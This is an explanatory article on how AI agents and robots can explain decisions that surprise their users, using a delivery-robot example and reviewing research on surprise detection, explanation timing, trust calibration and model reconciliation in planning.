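# Explaining an agent's decision when it differs from what the user expected

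## What an informative explanation is and why it has two aims

An informative explanation is the account an artificial agent gives of a decision its user did not expect. Suppose a robot is delivering a parcel from an office building's post room to a desk on the far side. A short corridor leads straight there, but the robot takes a longer route. The woman at the desk, who can follow its position on her screen, expected it to use the corridor and asks why it didn't. The difference between the route she expected and the route the robot took is an *expectation mismatch*, and an informative explanation must account for it.

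The agent could also be a planning program that draws up a hospital rota, a decision aid that recommends a treatment, or an assistant built on a language model. In each case, someone has to choose whether to accept a decision that looks wrong to them, and sometimes the decision is wrong.

Research on such answers belongs to explainable AI (XAI), the field that aims to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, follow the field back to the expert systems of the early 1980s, programs such as MYCIN that encoded a specialist's reasoning. The earliest explanations were nearly unprocessed traces of that reasoning, which Rosenfeld and Richardson think are fit mainly for debugging. They also quote a 1999 definition by Gregor and Benbasat that is closer to the case of the woman at the desk, in which the purpose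 of an explanation is "adjusting a misunderstanding or reconciling differences". The definition doesn't specify whose misunderstanding it is, and either her picture of the building or the robot's may be out of date.

### Where it sits among other explanations

A robot can report many true things about its route without answering the user's question. In *Different XAI for different HRI*, Sheh (2017) proposed categories of explanation for human-robot interaction (HRI), to match what users and applications need with what the various AI techniques can supply. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vilone and Longo, 2020), a systematic review of about 350 articles, describes Sheh's five types roughly as follows.

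- *Teaching* explanations inform people about the concepts a system has learned, for instance that walls and other obstacles limit where it can go.
- *Introspective tracing* explanations serve to find the cause of a fault and a remedy for it.
- *Introspective informative* explanations account for a decision from the reasoning behind it, so that person and system work together better.
- *Post-hoc* explanations account for a decision without necessarily following the reasoning that produced it.
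- *Execution* explanations do the same for the carrying out of the decision.

The woman wants an introspective informative explanation. "Introspective" means that the explanation draws on the process that actually produced the decision. This type seems to differ from tracing mainly in what people know when they ask. An engineer who traces a fault knows that something broke, while the woman at the desk does not know whether anything did.

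Vilone and Longo illustrate the post-hoc and execution types with a robot that describes its path from one point to another and all the movements along it. The description can mention features of the surroundings that went into the plan, but it leaves out the other paths the robot considered and why it rejected them. *Why did the Robot do That?*, a document on trust in military robots, gives an example in which the robot recounts that it started from a certain room, went along a corridor, took the elevator, crossed a bridge, passed the kitchen and arrived. Each statement may be true, but a person who wanted to know why the robot had not gone another way would not find out.

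Sheh and Monteath soon replaced the list of types with three dimensions called source, depth and scope (*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, 2018).

*Source* is where the explanatory information comes from. An introspective explanation uses information from the process that made the decision, and that information keeps the meaning it had there. A post-hoc rationalisation, as Sheh and Monteath call it, comes from a separate module that watches the system from outside, with no more information than any other observer, and composes an account that fits. They allow for a continuum between the two. They argue that the difference matters by analogy with curve fitting. Just as infinitely many functions pass through a single data point, infinitely many explanations fit a single decision. More decisions rule out some explanations, but only one explanation matches the underlying process.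 A rationalisation that fits every decision so far may therefore fail on the next, and only probing can reveal where it will fail. Users are poorly placed to notice because the two kinds of explanation can look identical to them.

Being introspective is no guarantee of being useful, though. Any program on a deterministic computer could, in the limit, print out its memory at every instruction, and a neural network could print all its weights and activations. Sheh and Monteath call these "Execution" versions of introspective explanation, and dismiss them as neither understandable nor efficient. (The word has moved: in Vilone and Longo's account of the 2017 scheme, execution explanations keep company with the post-hoc ones.)

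*Depth* is how far back the explanation goes. An attribute explanation covers only the current case and the current model. It may just identify the features that mattered ("the map and the crowd sensor"), or it may also describe how they mattered ("I avoid a crowded corridor whenever another way is open"). A model explanation also covers how the model came to be that way. In Sheh and Monteath's example, someone asks a service robot why it went the long way around the building, and it answers, "Because Fred told me to go that way last week."

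*Scope* is what the explanation is about. If it concerns a particular decision or group of decisions, its scope is justification; otherwise it is teaching, as when someone asks how far an input would have to move before the decision changed. (The paper's section on legal compliance swaps the names of depth and scope.) The word "justification" can mislead in this literature. Rosenfeld and Richardson use it to mean an argument that a decision is correct, which need have no connection with how the system reached it.

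On these dimensions, the scope of an informative explanation is justification, since it concerns one surprising decision. Its depth varies: mentioning the crowd sensor may be enough, or the user may need to hear about Fred. People disagree about the source. Sheh and Monteath hold that a plausible account may be enough for an ordinary surprised user, while Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz call post-hoc rationalisations "highly problematic" for robots that share spaces with people. But Sheh and Monteath also write that when something has gone wrong, a rationalisation has limited relevance to the underlying fault. If the surprised user might be looking at a fault, Sheh and Monteath's own reasoning favours a *faithful* explanation, one that names the factors that produced the decision.

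### Surprise and the foil

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out how people explain things to one another, arguing that designers of explainable systems had mostly relied on their own intuitions. One of his findings, as Vilone and Longo summarise it, is that people look for explanations when events run against their intuition. For example, a user would be more likely to ask why a delivery robot took an unexpected corridor than why it took the obvious one.

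A user's expectations follow from her *mental model*, her beliefs about the task, the world and the agent. When the agent does something the model doesn't predict, some part of the model is in doubt and may need repair. Rosenfeld and Richardson attribute a view of this kind to Roger Schank, who held that explanations deal with anomalies, situations that do not fit a person's internal model of the world. In *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai and Nagai (2021) report a similar point from the psychologist Bertram Malle, that people seek explanations to remove contradictions among the things they know. Malle also gives a second motive, keeping social dealings in order, so surprise is not the only reason people seek explanations. A trainee may also ask about an ordinary decision to learn from it.

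Research on robots also links the need for explanation to surprise. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a study of home assistants, concluded that they should explain themselves in surprising situations. According to *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review, people typically need an explanation when the plan the robot is executing differs from the one they expected. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who wants to know the reason for an unfamiliar turn.

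Surprise also shapes the question. Miller's central claim is that when people ask why event P happened, they are asking why it happened instead of some other event Q, which he calls the *foil*. For the woman at the desk, the foil is the short corridor. She may never mention it, but "why did you do that?" usually implies "instead of what I expected".

What counts as a good explanation depends on the foil. Miller's running example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Someone asks why it labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. Miller's table also lists a spider as having no wings and eight eyes, but the program doesn't need to mention these because the leg count already distinguishes a spider from a beetle. Later the person points out that an octopus can have eight legs too, and asks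 why the label was not octopus. The leg count doesn't distinguish a spider from this new foil, so although the decision is the same, the program has to give a different explanation, that its function is only to classify arthropods.

*Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar et al., 2019) warns that users who get no explanation make one up, because people attribute beliefs and intentions to robots as they do to other people. The made-up explanation may not match anything inside the machine, and often it is that the machine is broken. *Explanation to Avert Surprise* (2018) treats this as a main problem with leaving surprises unexplained, because users mistake correct behaviour for a fault and gradually lose trust.

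### What can lie behind a mismatch

The robot may be faulty, but an expectation mismatch shows only that the agent's decision differed from the user's prediction. At least six different things can cause that.

| Cause of the mismatch | Why the delivery robot took the long way round | Who has something to correct |
|---|---|---|
| The user lacks a fact | A water leak blocks the short corridor, and she has not heard of it | The user |
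| The user misjudges the agent's goal or abilities | The short corridor ends in a flight of steps, and the robot cannot climb | The user |
| The user cannot follow the reasoning | The robot carries other parcels too, and this way is quicker over the whole round | The user |
| The agent has a false belief | Its map still shows a leak that a plumber fixed yesterday | The agent |
| The agent has the wrong goal, by instruction or by inference | Someone sent it round the outside for one afternoon, and it took this as a standing order | The agent, or whoever instructed it |
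| The two want different things | The building's manager has set it to keep the corridor quiet, and she wants her parcel | Neither, on the facts |

Sakai and Nagai give a household example of a missing fact. A user asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink and believes there is one in the refrigerator, but the robot heads for the pantry. The explanation is that the user's younger brother drank the one in the refrigerator that morning. Sakai and Nagai also ask how the new drink will be cold, since drinks in the pantry are warm. The robot plans to pour it over ice. In this second case, the user may have all the facts but not have thought of the plan.

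Sakai and Nagai also explain why people often misjudge a robot's abilities. Robots and people have different bodies and can do different things, so they plan from different models, and a robot cannot always behave as a person would in its place. *Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem in video games, where players get frustrated with computer-controlled characters that face barriers the players cannot see.

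Sado and colleagues discuss agents that monitor their own plans and notice when events diverge from them. They attribute such divergence to flawed knowledge of the domain, inaccurate perception, or a factor the agent has not observed. Any of these can also give an agent false beliefs and lead it to a decision that surprises a better-informed user. Sheh and Monteath mention the more alarming possibility of a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon.

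The rows are less distinct than a table suggests. Sado and colleagues describe WHY-Plan, a method by Korpan and Epstein for explaining a robot's navigation, which produces answers such as "Although a somewhat shorter route exists, I think mine is a lot less crowded." The robot's objective is to avoid crowds, and the method takes the questioner's objective to be the shortest path. The same answer could be given in two different situations. The questioner may have assumed that the robot was also after the shortest path, and the answer then corrects her mistake about its goal. Or she may have known about the crowds and would still rather be early, in which case the answer tells her nothing new and she and the robot disagree.

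Causes can also combine. Suppose the woman never heard of the leak, and the plumber has fixed it. Her mental model is poorer than the robot's, but it still gives the right answer. Telling her only about the leak would add a fact to her model but make her prediction worse.

### Why there are two aims

The agent can rarely tell which row of the table applies. If it could, explaining would be fairly easy. Where the user lacked a fact, misjudged a goal or lost track of what was happening, the agent would correct her mental model until the decision made sense in it, which planning researchers call *model reconciliation*. Where the agent was wrong, it would say so.

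The robot's map shows a leak in both the blocked-corridor case and the stale-map case, although in the second the plumber has already fixed it. The robot computes both its route and its explanation from its stored information. Because that information is the same in both cases, the explanation is too. A better method of composing explanations would not change this. New evidence could, and its most likely source is the person who has just objected.

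The errors that come up for explanation are mostly ones the agent has not detected, because an agent that was sure of its error would ordinarily have changed its route and would have nothing to explain. An agent may have doubts, for example if the entry about the leak has an old date, but this helps only a little. Wrong goals are harder to detect than wrong beliefs, because an agent that judges its decision by the wrong goal will find that the decision does well.

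The same explanation therefore has two aims. It should lead a user who is mistaken about the corridor to accept the route, and it should help a user who is right about the corridor see that the robot has erred. Both users receive the same message, so any difference in how they respond must come from what each of them knows. The explanation can only draw on that knowledge by stating something the user can check against it.

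If the robot answers "I am taking the east side, then the lift", it helps neither user. "This is the best available route" may reassure the mistaken user, but it will reassure the user who is right just as well. "The short corridor is blocked by a water leak" helps both. A user who has not heard of the leak learns the missing fact, and a user who walked through that corridor on dry carpet ten minutes ago learns that the robot is wrong and what it is wrong about. A *checkable explanation* is one that, like this answer, states a premise the user can test against the world or her own knowledge. Miller's arthropod program also gives one when someone asks how it arrived at eight legs, by highlighting the legs it counted on the image so that the person can count them too.

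The literature tends to take up one aim at a time. Rosenfeld and Richardson discuss explanations that help convince people that the agent's solution is correct and build trust so that people accept its decisions. Sheh (2017), in *Why did you do that?*, worries instead that as robots learn more complex behaviour, it becomes hard to ensure that people can correct their errors. Vilone and Longo list both aims separately among the reasons for explaining: to justify a decision, and to control a system by finding its flaws. Trust has received more attention than finding errors. Anjomshoae and colleagues sorted 62 studies of explaining robots and agents by their stated motives, placing some under several headings. They counted 22 under trust and 3 under debugging. These counts are a rough indicator, since a study filed under transparency may also address errors.

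At least one system was designed for both purposes. Sado and colleagues describe work by Hayes and Shah in which a robot answers questions about its control program, such as "Why didn't you do that?" The answers are meant to help its human co-workers align their mental models with the robot and recognise when its controller is defective.

The two aims can conflict. Vilone and Longo's glossary of the field separates three qualities that are easy to confuse: *cognitive relief*, how far an explanation reduces the user's surprise; *persuasiveness*, its capacity to convince users to do certain things; and *effectiveness*, its capacity to help users make good decisions. An eloquent account of a leak that no longer exists could score well on relief and persuasiveness while the woman waits longer than necessary for her parcel.

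### Trust and reliance

Judging whether an explanation has met both aims requires separating trust from reliance, which everyday speech runs together. *Trust* is an attitude. Sado and colleagues' description of it is most sensibly read as the operator's belief that the agent will help achieve the operator's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability, although their wording oddly makes trust the agent's own willingness to help. *Reliance* is whether the user acts on the agent's decision. The woman may say in a survey that she trusts the robot and then walk down to fetch the parcel herself, or she may distrust it thoroughly but wait because she cannot leave her desk.

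*Overreliance* is following the agent when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting its decision when it is right. An explanation that only makes users more compliant reduces underreliance but increases overreliance, because users accept more pointless detours as well as more correct ones. To meet both aims, an explanation has to make users more likely to follow a correct decision and less likely to follow a mistaken one.

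*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the agent is in the situation at hand. Suppose the robot is excellent on ordinary days but poor in the week after building works, when its map is out of date. A user who always trusts it moderately may be right on average, but she will doubt it too much on ordinary days and too little after building works. A user with calibrated trust would accept its decisions on most days and ask questions when she sees scaffolding.

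The reasons a user should trust the system also vary. Sheh and Monteath name three requirements: competence at the task, honesty, meaning a transparent and accountable process, and alignment, meaning that the system has no ulterior motive and nobody has compromised it. Using an outdated map is a failure of competence. Inventing a reason for the detour would be a failure of honesty even if the detour were correct. Alignment is in question when the robot keeps the corridor quiet for the building's manager, because the woman at the desk may find it competent but still wonder whose interests it serves.

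Better calibrated trust plausibly increases acceptance of robots among people who start out too suspicious, but it should reduce acceptance among those who start out too credulous. Some authors expect calibration and acceptance to rise together. *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots* (Papagni, 2022) cites studies in which explanations fitted to non-experts support the calibration of trust and so the acceptance of robots in society. However, Sakai and Nagai report that people commonly believe that robots do not lie and that their knowledge is always correct. A user who believes this will accept the robot's claim about the leak, and may not think to mention that the carpet was dry.

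## Noticing that the user expected something else

The woman at the desk asked about the robot's route, which showed the robot that the route had surprised her. If she had kept quiet, the robot would have needed another way to tell, because neither its map nor its plan records what she expected. An agent can wait for a question, look for signs of confusion, or use a model of the user to predict which of its actions will surprise her. Only prediction can work before the user is surprised, since signs of confusion appear afterward and a question comes later still, if she asks one.

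### Waiting for a question

A user's question is good evidence of a mismatch. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) argues that this is especially true when the question comes from non-expert users who generally trust their household robots. An agent that waits for a question needs no sensors or user model to detect the mismatch, and it doesn't interrupt anyone. The question may also name the foil, which the agent would otherwise have to guess.

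In *When to explain*, Krause and Vossen (2020) list other reasons people ask for an explanation: mistrust of the decision, doubt about having understood the agent, ignorance of the subject, and plain curiosity. They want the agent to fit its explanation to the reason. They worry most about a user who knows nothing about the subject, because she cannot judge the decision herself and depends on the explanation being reliable.

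Krause and Vossen's main complaint is that most research assumes the user will ask for an explanation. A user who has decided the robot is broken has little reason to ask it anything, and a busy user may not get round to it. Krause and Vossen call questions and commands *direct triggers* for an explanation. They also count urgency as a direct trigger, for cases where the agent has noticed something the person overlooked and should speak up at once, as might happen in a home for elderly people.

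### Reading signs of confusion

Krause and Vossen also describe *indirect triggers*, which call for an explanation even though nobody has asked for one. One such trigger is visible or audible confusion. Lowered eyebrows with tightened eyelids suggest confusion, and so can head-scratching or the direction and length of a gaze. In speech, rising intonation can indicate uncertainty, and "um" signals more uncertainty than "uh". An agent that can detect confusion could check for it again after explaining, to find out whether the explanation worked.

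The other indirect triggers concern what the agent and the user believe and want. If the agent is uncertain because a signal was unclear or several solutions look equally likely, it should explain why its decision may not deserve trust. If its beliefs conflict with the user's, it should try to resolve the conflict. If the two understand each other but disagree about the plan, the explanation should either bring them to agree or let the user make an informed choice to disregard the agent. For example, a user may know that the manager wants the corridor quiet and still want her parcel.

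Krause and Vossen offered this as a first classification and had not yet built it into an agent. Other researchers have looked for the signs themselves. *Uh, This One?*, by Stiber, Bohus and Andrist, examined how gaze, head pose and hand movements during physical tasks differ between moments when people are stuck and moments when they are not. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) asked people online what might indicate that they need an explanation, and catalogued 17 indicators in user behaviour, 8 in system events, and 14 in emotions or physical reactions. These are self-reports, so anyone building a detector from them should first check that people really behave that way.

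It is less clear how well a machine can read such signs. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people observing an assembly task spotted a robot's conversational mistakes most reliably by noticing when the user was confused. The paper's title indicates that robots themselves are bad at detecting their mistakes.

A series of competitions now lets teams compare their detectors. The *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025) supplied facial, head-pose and speech features from 16 hours of conversation between people and robots. It set two tasks, detecting errors from the system's perspective and detecting them from the user's. The two perspectives can differ, as when a correct action looks like an error to the user. The *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026) notes that detectors tend to react to errors that have already happened, and it made anticipating errors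 part of the competition.

Even a perfect confusion detector would leave two problems. First, the user may be confused about her own task rather than the agent. *Predicting When and What to Explain From Multimodal Eye Tracking*, a study of people cooking with an agent in a virtual kitchen, therefore separates moments when the user needs an explanation of the agent's decision from moments when the user needs help. Second, the detector has to see the user, but the delivery robot is in a corridor across the building while the woman frowns at her screen.

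### Predicting surprise from common expectations

Melinda Gervasio and colleagues at SRI International became interested in predicting users' surprise after their own agents confused them. While developing agents for mixed teams of people and machines, they sometimes saw one suddenly turn away from its destination. They write in *Explanation to Avert Surprise* that they almost always thought at first that something was wrong with the agent, then found on inspection that it had a good reason, such as a more urgent task.

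Gervasio and colleagues sort explanations by purpose. *Inform* explanations answer simple questions about goals and plans, *Prime* explanations give a person what she needs to help the agent, and *Reconcile* explanations address a violated expectation, which makes them informative explanations in the sense used here. They think a Reconcile explanation works best before the consequences of the decision are apparent. In their example, a firefighting drone warns its supervisor that it is about to divert to a fire that is growing faster than expected. The warning spares her a worrying surprise and gives her time to change the plan, for instance by keeping that drone on course and sending another. Explaining in advance can therefore help to correct the agent as well as to convince the user.

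To predict surprise, an agent needs some idea of what the user expects. Gervasio and colleagues assumed that people and agents on a cooperative team share the same objectives, and worked out what a sensible teammate would expect instead of building a full model of the user. This gave them seven triggers, which they don't claim are exhaustive.

| Trigger | What the user expects | How the agent can anticipate the surprise |
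|---|---|---|
| Historical deviation | The agent will act as it has in similar situations | Compare the action with logs of past behaviour |
| Unusual situation | Normal operation | Check whether the conditions behind the action are rare |
| Human knowledge limitation | The agent has the same information as she does | Check whether the decision rests on information she lacks |
| Preference violation | The agent will keep to stated preferences | Check whether the plan breaks one |
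| Indistinguishable effects | The agent will do the obvious thing | Look for a different action with a similar outcome |
| Plan deviation | The agent will follow its plan, or at least keep its direction and target | Look for a significant change in either |
| Indirect trajectory | The agent will move towards its goal | Compare its real destination with the one its path suggests |

The trigger also determines what the agent should tell the user. A drone that enters a no-fly zone should acknowledge the violation and give the reason, such as dangerous winds elsewhere. If the agent has changed its plan because of a target the user didn't know about, naming the target may be enough, but if it has only reordered goals the user already knew, it must also explain why it did so.

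The delivery robot's detour would set off several of these triggers. The robot has always used the short corridor, it has information about a leak, and its path leads away from the desk. It can work all this out without knowing anything about the woman, which makes the approach easy to apply. But the assumption of shared objectives fails when the robot is keeping the corridor quiet for the manager. The name "human knowledge limitation" also implies that the human is the one who lacks information. A robot with an out-of-date map would wrongly conclude this about the woman, though it would still explain at the right moment.

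Gervasio and colleagues' only test was a study of four people in mid-2017. Participants looked at snapshots of a fictional fire and rescue operation and tried to work out what the drones were doing. In one condition, they could see the drones' assignments and ask basic questions. In the other, they also got pop-up explanations of some decisions in advance. All four found the pop-ups useful, and one singled out those about anything "counterintuitive". The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how often the triggers for these explanations fire when nobody is surprised, or how many surprises they miss.

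### Storing the actions the user expects

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, by Cong Wang, Roberto Calandra and Verena Klös, reduces the model of the user to a list of the actions she expects to come after each action. The method is for robots whose program holds beliefs about the world, goals (the "desires"), and a library of plans. When an event calls for a plan and the robot's beliefs satisfy the plan's conditions, the robot adopts the plan as an intention.

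In one example, a user asks a robot to load the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, so she expects it to go there first, but it goes to the dishwasher because the dishwasher is closed and the robot cannot open it with its hands full. The method for detecting this kind of surprise has three steps.

1. *Store.* For each action *a*, the robot keeps a set N(*a*) of the actions the user expects next. A programmer can leave the sets empty, in which case the robot explains every new sequence once, or fill them with pairs that belong together, such as opening a door and going through it. Each user can have her own store, since the person who ordered the cleaning knows why the robot is heading for the kitchen and someone else may not.
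2. *Test.* When the robot adopts a plan, it goes through each pair of consecutive actions, *a*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ₊₁. If *a*ᵢ₊₁ is not in N(*a*ᵢ), it counts as surprising, and the robot explains it before carrying it out.
3. *Update.* The robot adds *a*ᵢ₊₁ to N(*a*ᵢ), and from then on treats that step as expected.

(One sentence in the paper reverses the pair in the test. The algorithm itself has it this way round.)

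Suppose the store lists only "go to the table" after "enter the kitchen", and the robot plans to enter the kitchen, go to the dishwasher and open it. Going to the dishwasher is not on the list, so the robot explains that the dishwasher is closed and that it will open it. A second algorithm composes this explanation from the conditions that led to the plan and the actions that will change them. The robot then adds "go to the dishwasher" to the list, so it doesn't explain that step the next time.

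The update seems to be the weak point, because it records the action without the circumstances. Suppose the delivery robot used this method and explained its detour on Monday, when the corridor was flooded. By Friday the plumber has fixed the flooding, but the robot's map is out of date and it takes the detour again. The store lists the detour as expected, so the robot stays silent even though the woman now has more reason to be surprised. Making entries expire after a while would reduce this problem. A smaller gap is that the loop compares only actions within one plan, so it never tests the first action of a new plan unless the program carries over the last action of the previous one.

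An action can also be unexpected without being very surprising. Foster and Keane argue in *Surprise as a Metacognitive Sense of Explanatory Difficulty* that people's surprise reflects how hard they find an event to explain. A user may not have predicted the detour, but if she can see the puddle, she can explain it at once. The store of expected actions would still trigger an explanation.

Wang and colleagues built a prototype in simulation but did not try the trigger out on users. They did test the assumption behind it in an online survey. Thirty-three volunteers from academic institutions each responded to at least three of six scenarios, which described a household task in a kitchen and an action by the robot that was likely to be unexpected. For each scenario, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Across 120 responses, each extra point of surprise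 multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62).

The link between surprise and wanting an explanation is plausible and the estimate is large, but the survey only partly supports using surprise as the trigger for an explanation. No scenario showed the robot doing something routine, so the survey doesn't show how often people want explanations of ordinary behaviour. The 120 responses also came from only 33 people, and the regression as described treats the responses as independent, so its interval is probably too narrow.

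The volunteers also rated how useful they found six kinds of explanation, again from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave the key circumstances behind the action averaged 4.38, and longer accounts of the robot's beliefs averaged 3.88. Explanations that only named the action scored 1.53, and those that only named the overall goal scored 1.59. Noticing the user's surprise is therefore of little use if the agent then only names its action, for example by saying "I am going to the dishwasher."

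### Before or after the event

Predicting a user's surprise is useful only if an early explanation helps more than a late one. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared early and late explanations of robot failures in an online study. The 186 participants watched videos of a robot that had to fetch a screw and put it in a caddy of gearbox parts. The robot failed because the screw bin was empty, someone moved the bin, or the caddy was out of reach.

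Each participant saw all three failures, each with a different system. The base system said only that it could not complete its task. The reactive system waited until an action failed and then named that action, for example by saying that it could not pick a screw because it could not detect one. The proactive system kept checking the assumptions its task depended on. When one no longer held, it said so and announced what it could not do as a result.

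| | Base | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| Agreed that the robot explained at an appropriate time (1 to 7) | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |
| Identified the cause, bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Identified the cause, bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Identified the cause, caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Participants who preferred it | 7 | 49 | 127 |

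The proactive explanations did best in every row, but they came earlier and were also the only ones that gave the underlying cause, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of content. The timing ratings suggest that content mattered, because people rated the reactive system's timing as more appropriate than the base system's even though both gave their messages at the same point.

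The empty bin also shows that a true explanation can mislead. With the base system, about 5% of participants thought the bin held screws that the robot had failed to detect. With the reactive system, which reported that it could not detect a screw, 52% thought so.

*Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) tested a different kind of advance explanation, a description of how a robot would normally behave. Sixty people supervised a small robot as it crossed three large picture maps, while they played Snake, a video game they could not pause. They had to press a button if the robot entered a certain type of square, such as the comets on a map of space. Half of them were also told that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. The robot still entered one on two of its three runs.

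Rosenthal and Carter used the game to measure trust, since someone absorbed in Snake is not watching the robot. The explanation had no overall effect on play or on how much people said they trusted the robot. On the first two maps, people who had heard it pressed more keys and lost less often, but the difference was gone by the third map. This interaction was significant for key presses (p = 0.045) and losses (p = 0.014), but the pairwise comparisons between conditions were not, so the early benefit is tentative.

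The explanation did not make people slower to report errors, and it may have helped them recognise errors. People who heard it and then saw the robot enter a forbidden square rated malfunction higher than people who saw a run without errors. Without the explanation, ratings after an error fell between those of these two groups and did not differ reliably from either. This makes sense, because someone who knows what a robot is supposed to avoid can tell when it has failed to.

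Neither experiment covers the woman's case, in which a robot makes a correct but surprising decision and could explain it before or after she notices. In 2025 Wang and colleagues still listed the timing of explanations as future work.

### Explaining too much and too little

An agent that decides for itself when to explain can err by explaining a decision that surprised nobody or by staying silent about one that surprised the user. Needless explanations take up her attention, and after enough of them she may stop listening and miss the one that would have revealed an out-of-date map. If the agent stays silent, she has to guess what happened, and if the agent was wrong, she may not get the chance to correct it.

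How readily an agent should explain depends on the relative harm of these errors. If *p* is the probability that the user is surprised, *n* the harm done by a needless explanation and *s* the harm done by silence when she is surprised, the agent should explain when *p* is greater than *n*/(*n* + *s*). If silence does nine times as much harm as a needless explanation, the agent should explain whenever the chance of surprise is above one in ten. A line of text on the woman's tracking screen disturbs her very little, so the robot can show one often. A spoken message during a phone call disturbs her more. Sakai and Nagai recommend postponing the explanation if the user is busy with something important, and omitting it if it would not interest her. They also suggest including "explain" among the robot's possible actions, so that an ordinary learning algorithm can find out when explaining is worthwhile.

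Some evidence suggests that agents shouldn't explain everything. *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024) showed 186 participants 16 videos covering seven types of situation, from successes to errors and inabilities, and asked whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. Explaining why was among the two best-rated responses in every type of situation except when the robot acted normally and succeeded. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) found no clear benefit from providing explanations at all, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none. However, the video study measured what viewers wanted, not how a needless explanation affects someone trying to work.

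The evidence on robots staying silent comes mainly from cases where the robot had failed. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) showed 372 people a robot failing to hand over a cup, without telling them that the cup was slightly out of its reach. The robot's movements revealed more about the cause in some conditions than in others, but participants in every condition thought the robot should explain. In the online study for *REX* (2024), a participant said that a robot that did nothing after a problem left the user "disappointed and frustrated". However, the robots that did better in that study could also repair the problem, so silence was not the only difference.

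When the robot is right but looks wrong, there are fewer signs that the user expected something else. The SRI team suspected faults even in agents they had built themselves. Stange and Kopp, in *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation*, warn that users may also suspect the robot of deliberately refusing to cooperate, and accept it less as a result.

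## Finding the facts that close the gap between the agent's model and the user's

Once the delivery robot has reason to think that its route surprised the woman at the desk, it has to choose what to tell her. Its map and schedule may hold thousands of facts, most of which have nothing to do with her surprise. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions to reach a goal, define model reconciliation precisely as a search for corrections to the user's model that would make the robot's plan the best one in that model too.

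*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method. Earlier planners mostly explained a plan using their own model of the task, which Chakraborti and colleagues call a "soliloquy". A soliloquy may be enough for an engineer who knows the program thoroughly, but it fails a user whose model of the task is different, because she judges the plan by her own model.

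### Two models and one plan

A planning model consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions that must hold before the agent can take it, effects on the world, and a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, and the best plan has the lowest total cost.

Model reconciliation needs two models, the robot's own model *R* and its estimate *H* of the user's model. The cost of a plan π in a model *M* is cost(π, *M*), and best(*M*) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The robot has picked a plan π that is best in its own model, so cost(π, *R*) = best(*R*). If π also has the lowest cost in *H*, the user has no better plan in mind and the robot has nothing to explain. The robot needs to explain its choice when cost(π, *H*) > best(*H*).

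To compare the models, the program breaks each into single statements, such as "the parcel starts in the post room" or "moving requires a lowered torso". A correction adds one statement to *H* or removes one, and must bring *H* closer to *R*. In the loosest sense, an explanation is any set of corrections *E* that makes the robot's plan look closer to the best. It is *complete* if it closes the gap entirely, so that cost(π, *H* + *E*) = best(*H* + *E*).

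Suppose the delivery robot can take three routes to the desk. The woman believes that route A takes 80 seconds, B 120 and C 150, so she expects the robot to take A. The robot's model includes three facts that she doesn't know. A door on A is locked after six, so the robot would have to wait 60 seconds for someone to open it. The floor on B is wet, which adds 25 seconds. A second door on A opens slowly, which adds 20 seconds. The robot therefore estimates 160 seconds for A, 145 for B and 150 for C, and chooses B. The table shows what she would conclude from each possible explanation.

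| What the robot tells her | A | B | C | Best route in her model | How much slower B looks than the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 120 | 150 | A | 40 |
| Wet floor | 80 | 145 | 150 | A | 65 |
| Slow door | 100 | 120 | 150 | A | 20 |
| Locked door | 140 | 120 | 150 | B | 0 |
| Wet floor and slow door | 100 | 145 | 150 | A | 45 |
| Locked door and wet floor | 140 | 145 | 150 | A | 5 |
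| Locked door and slow door | 160 | 120 | 150 | B | 0 |
| All three | 160 | 145 | 150 | B | 0 |

The locked door alone is a complete explanation, and no shorter one exists, which makes it *minimally complete*. But it is fragile. If she later sees a wet-floor sign on B, she will estimate that B takes 145 seconds, and A will again look 5 seconds faster. The explanation will then no longer support the robot's route, even though the explanation was true and the route is the quickest.

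An explanation is *monotonic* if the robot's plan stays optimal in the user's model whatever other true corrections she hears. Formally, cost(π, *H* + *E* + *F*) = best(*H* + *E* + *F*) for every set *F* of corrections the robot left out. The smallest monotonic explanation here includes both the locked door and the slow door. After hearing about both, she estimates 160 seconds for A and 120 for B, and learning about the wet floor would raise B only to 145.

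The wet floor is the only one of the three facts that concerns the route the robot took, and mentioning it alone makes the robot's choice harder to understand. A designer could easily make this mistake by using what Chakraborti and colleagues call a *plan patch*, a simple explanation that corrects the user's beliefs only about actions in the robot's plan. Here the plan patch would mention only the wet floor and omit the reason for taking B, which lies on A. At the other extreme, a *model patch* lists every difference between the two models. It is always complete and monotonic, but it may be very long.

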